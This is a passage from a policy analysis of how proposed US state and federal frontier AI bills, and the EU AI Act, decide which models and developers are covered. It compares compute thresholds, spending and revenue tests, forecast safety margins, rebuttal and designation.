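Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but their main objection is to its definition, which exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations from the waiting period. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below that threshold to outperform the older, larger models that a company could still use. The company would then do its research with the new model and lose little time.

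How strong this objection is depends on how long the wait is and how large the older models are. Suppose the wait is six months and the best model that has completed it used 3 × 10^25 operations. A new model just under 10^25 would match it if training had become three times as efficient in those six months, which is a ninefold gain per year. The table shows the yearly gain needed in other cases.

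| Compute of the older model | Three-month wait | Six-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 16-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 × 10^25 | 81-fold | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 10^26 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

If the older models were only slightly above the line, a threefold yearly gain would be enough for the exemption to undermine a year-long wait, but not a three-month one. A longer wait therefore gives companies more reason to use the exemption. McCandlish said that some of Anthropic's 2026 models used much less than 10^26, so the upper rows are plausible. The exemption is less useful if the strongest models used more than 10^26, as the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov suspects. But these figures assume ordinary progress, and a company with a legal reason to build the best possible small model would probably try harder than usual.

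Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it entirely could make a company wait before using even a tiny model in an experiment. A narrower rule might exempt a small model only if it is no better at AI research than the models that have already completed the wait. Someone would have to test the small model, but it would already exist, so nobody would need to forecast its abilities.

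### The federal drafts

The federal proposals mostly started from the state definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, largely follows the state laws' definition of a frontier model but adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California does. The draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, so California couldn't lower its own threshold in that period if the federal one proved too high.

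Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on larger developers. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a developer is large if it spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue in that time. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

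Trahan outlined a revised version in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would set a federal floor for AI legislation and treat recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. A floor would let a state correct a federal threshold that was too high by setting a lower one. SB 53 would discourage California from doing so, because it directs the state's reviewers to match a federal definition where they reasonably can.

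Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns of a drawback to this flexibility. If five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would have to follow different rules in each. That is a real burden, but the companies above these thresholds can afford lawyers, and a mistake in a single national definition could be harder to fix.

Congress was considering two other frontier AI bills by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If efficiency tripled each year, any compute threshold in a bill with that delay would be about five times too high by the time its duties began.

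| Bill | Compute line | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1 (California) | 10^25 | Embedded evaluators only at large developers | Introduced |
| SB 27 (California) | 10^25 | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act | Largely follows the state laws | Large: more than $500 million in annual revenue | Discussion draft |
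| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10^26 | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Revised in November |

### A low filter and then a test

A legislature can make corrections less urgent by setting a low compute threshold and using it, as Heim and Koessler proposed, only to decide which models need testing. Whether a model carries the expensive duties then depends on its test results, so a threshold that is too low leads to little more than some unnecessary tests.

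The results arrive only after training, and the model could be stolen before then. Duties that matter during training, such as protecting the model against theft, therefore have to start at the compute line. This makes a low line more burdensome, though still much less so than applying every duty there.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has one requirement for a company's size and another for the capabilities of its AI systems. Its measures of size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI and training runs above 10^26 operations. Requiring both size and capability exempts large companies with weak models, but also small companies with dangerous ones. To cover those small companies, a law would have to apply to any company that meets either requirement.

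### How wide a safety margin has to be

A law can also use the developer's own forecast to decide which models must be tested. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 70% on some benchmark, and developers have to forecast their scores before training. If the duty to test begins at a forecast of 70%, about half the models that will score exactly 70% would not be covered, because about half the forecasts are too low. The duty therefore has to begin at a lower forecast, and how much lower depends on how accurate forecasts are.

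Assume that the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. Their standard deviation is then about 1.25 times the average error, and one forecast in 20 is too low by more than 1.645 standard deviations. To miss only one in 20 of the models at the danger level, the legislature needs

margin = 1.645 × 1.25 × average error ≈ 2 × average error

To miss only one in 100, it needs about three times the average error.

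Counting the extra models takes two more assumptions. The first is that every developer's scores follow the S-curve used earlier, with a guessing floor of 25% and a slope of 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute. The second is that lowering a compute line tenfold multiplies the number of models above it by about 2.2, as in Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 2028. The table starts with ten models at or above the danger level and uses average errors of the sizes researchers have found.

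| Average error | Margin | Testing starts at a forecast of | Compute needed for that score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70% | Same as the danger level | 10 |
| 2 points | 4 points | 66% | 1/1.4 of it | 11 |
| 6 points | 12 points | 58% | 1/2.8 of it | 14 |
| 18 points | 37 points | 33% | 1/50 of it | 38 |

If forecasts are off by 6 points on average, the regulator would test four extra models to avoid missing most of the borderline ones, which seems worthwhile. If they are off by 18 points, testing would start barely above the guessing rate, so the forecast would rule out almost no models. In that case, a legislature might as well use a compute threshold, which is easier to check.

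The 12-point margin could bring in more extra models if the danger level is close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, 33 models were at or above 10^25 FLOP but only two were above 10^26. If models were spread out that unevenly, the margin would bring in about 25 extra models instead of four.

Past forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. If developers' forecasts were 6 points too low on average, with the same spread around that average, the margin would have to grow from 12 points to 18. Testing would then start at a forecast of about 52%, and seven extra models would need tests.

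Even that margin depends on the errors being independent and following a bell curve. If all the developers use the same method and it fails to predict a jump in ability, their forecasts will all be too low at once. For long tasks with no credit for partial success, where small models score zero, no reasonable margin in points would help. For such tasks, the law should require testing once a model reaches a given level of compute or a given score on the task's separate steps.

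### Rebuttal and designation

The EU AI Act has two ways to correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, contrasts the Commission's power to designate smaller models with the American bills' reliance on high compute, cost or revenue thresholds.

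A right of rebuttal gives the decision to a regulator who relies mostly on the company's own evidence. Before training, much of that evidence is a forecast, and the company benefits if the forecast is too low. A company whose model will score 6 points above the danger level could honestly forecast a score just below it. The safest response is to accept a rebuttal provisionally and end the exemption if tests of the finished model contradict the forecast. The Commission comes close to this by requiring a new notification when the facts change substantially, but a fixed date for retesting would leave less to the company's judgment.

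Designation can bring in a capable model that the threshold missed, but it may come too late. The regulator has to learn that the model exists, gather evidence and make a decision. If anyone can download the model, thousands of people may have copies by then. Designation is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Designation also makes planning harder, since a company that trained a model below the threshold in good faith could acquire new duties after release. Published criteria and a short grace period would ease that problem, though a grace period is hard to justify when people are already using the model to attack computer networks.

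### Covering companies instead of models

A law can avoid forecasting a model's abilities by covering developers with large budgets or revenues. Michigan's proposed House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. CSIS says the bill is not close to final approval.

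A company can check its accounts against a spending threshold before it starts training, and an auditor can verify them. A spending test also works better as algorithms become more efficient. If a company can get the same capability from a third of the compute, its compute use falls toward a compute threshold, but it will probably spend the savings on more research and stay above a spending threshold. Because coverage doesn't depend on release, the law can also reach models that the company uses only internally.

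A company's spending is still a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company could distill a capable model cheaply and stay outside the law, while a large one could have legal duties for a harmless translation model. LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer alone. Compute has the advantage of describing the model itself, but if the law aims to oversee how companies use AI to build more AI, the company is the more natural thing to regulate.

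*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes security and evaluation in its definition of spending, along with training, so extra safety work brings a company slightly closer to the threshold. According to PolicyRisk, the bill covers a company only if it has revenue as well as spending, so, like California's revenue test, it misses well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell.

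SB 27 has no revenue test, but Lifland and colleagues worry that its $1 billion spending test counts only research on models above 10^25 operations. A company could move part of its research to smaller models and drop out of the category. They also warn that startups could use the large developers' newest models for AI research without any waiting period, and that the results might then reach those developers. Counting all AI research spending would close the first gap but not the second, because the startups might be far too small for a spending test to cover.
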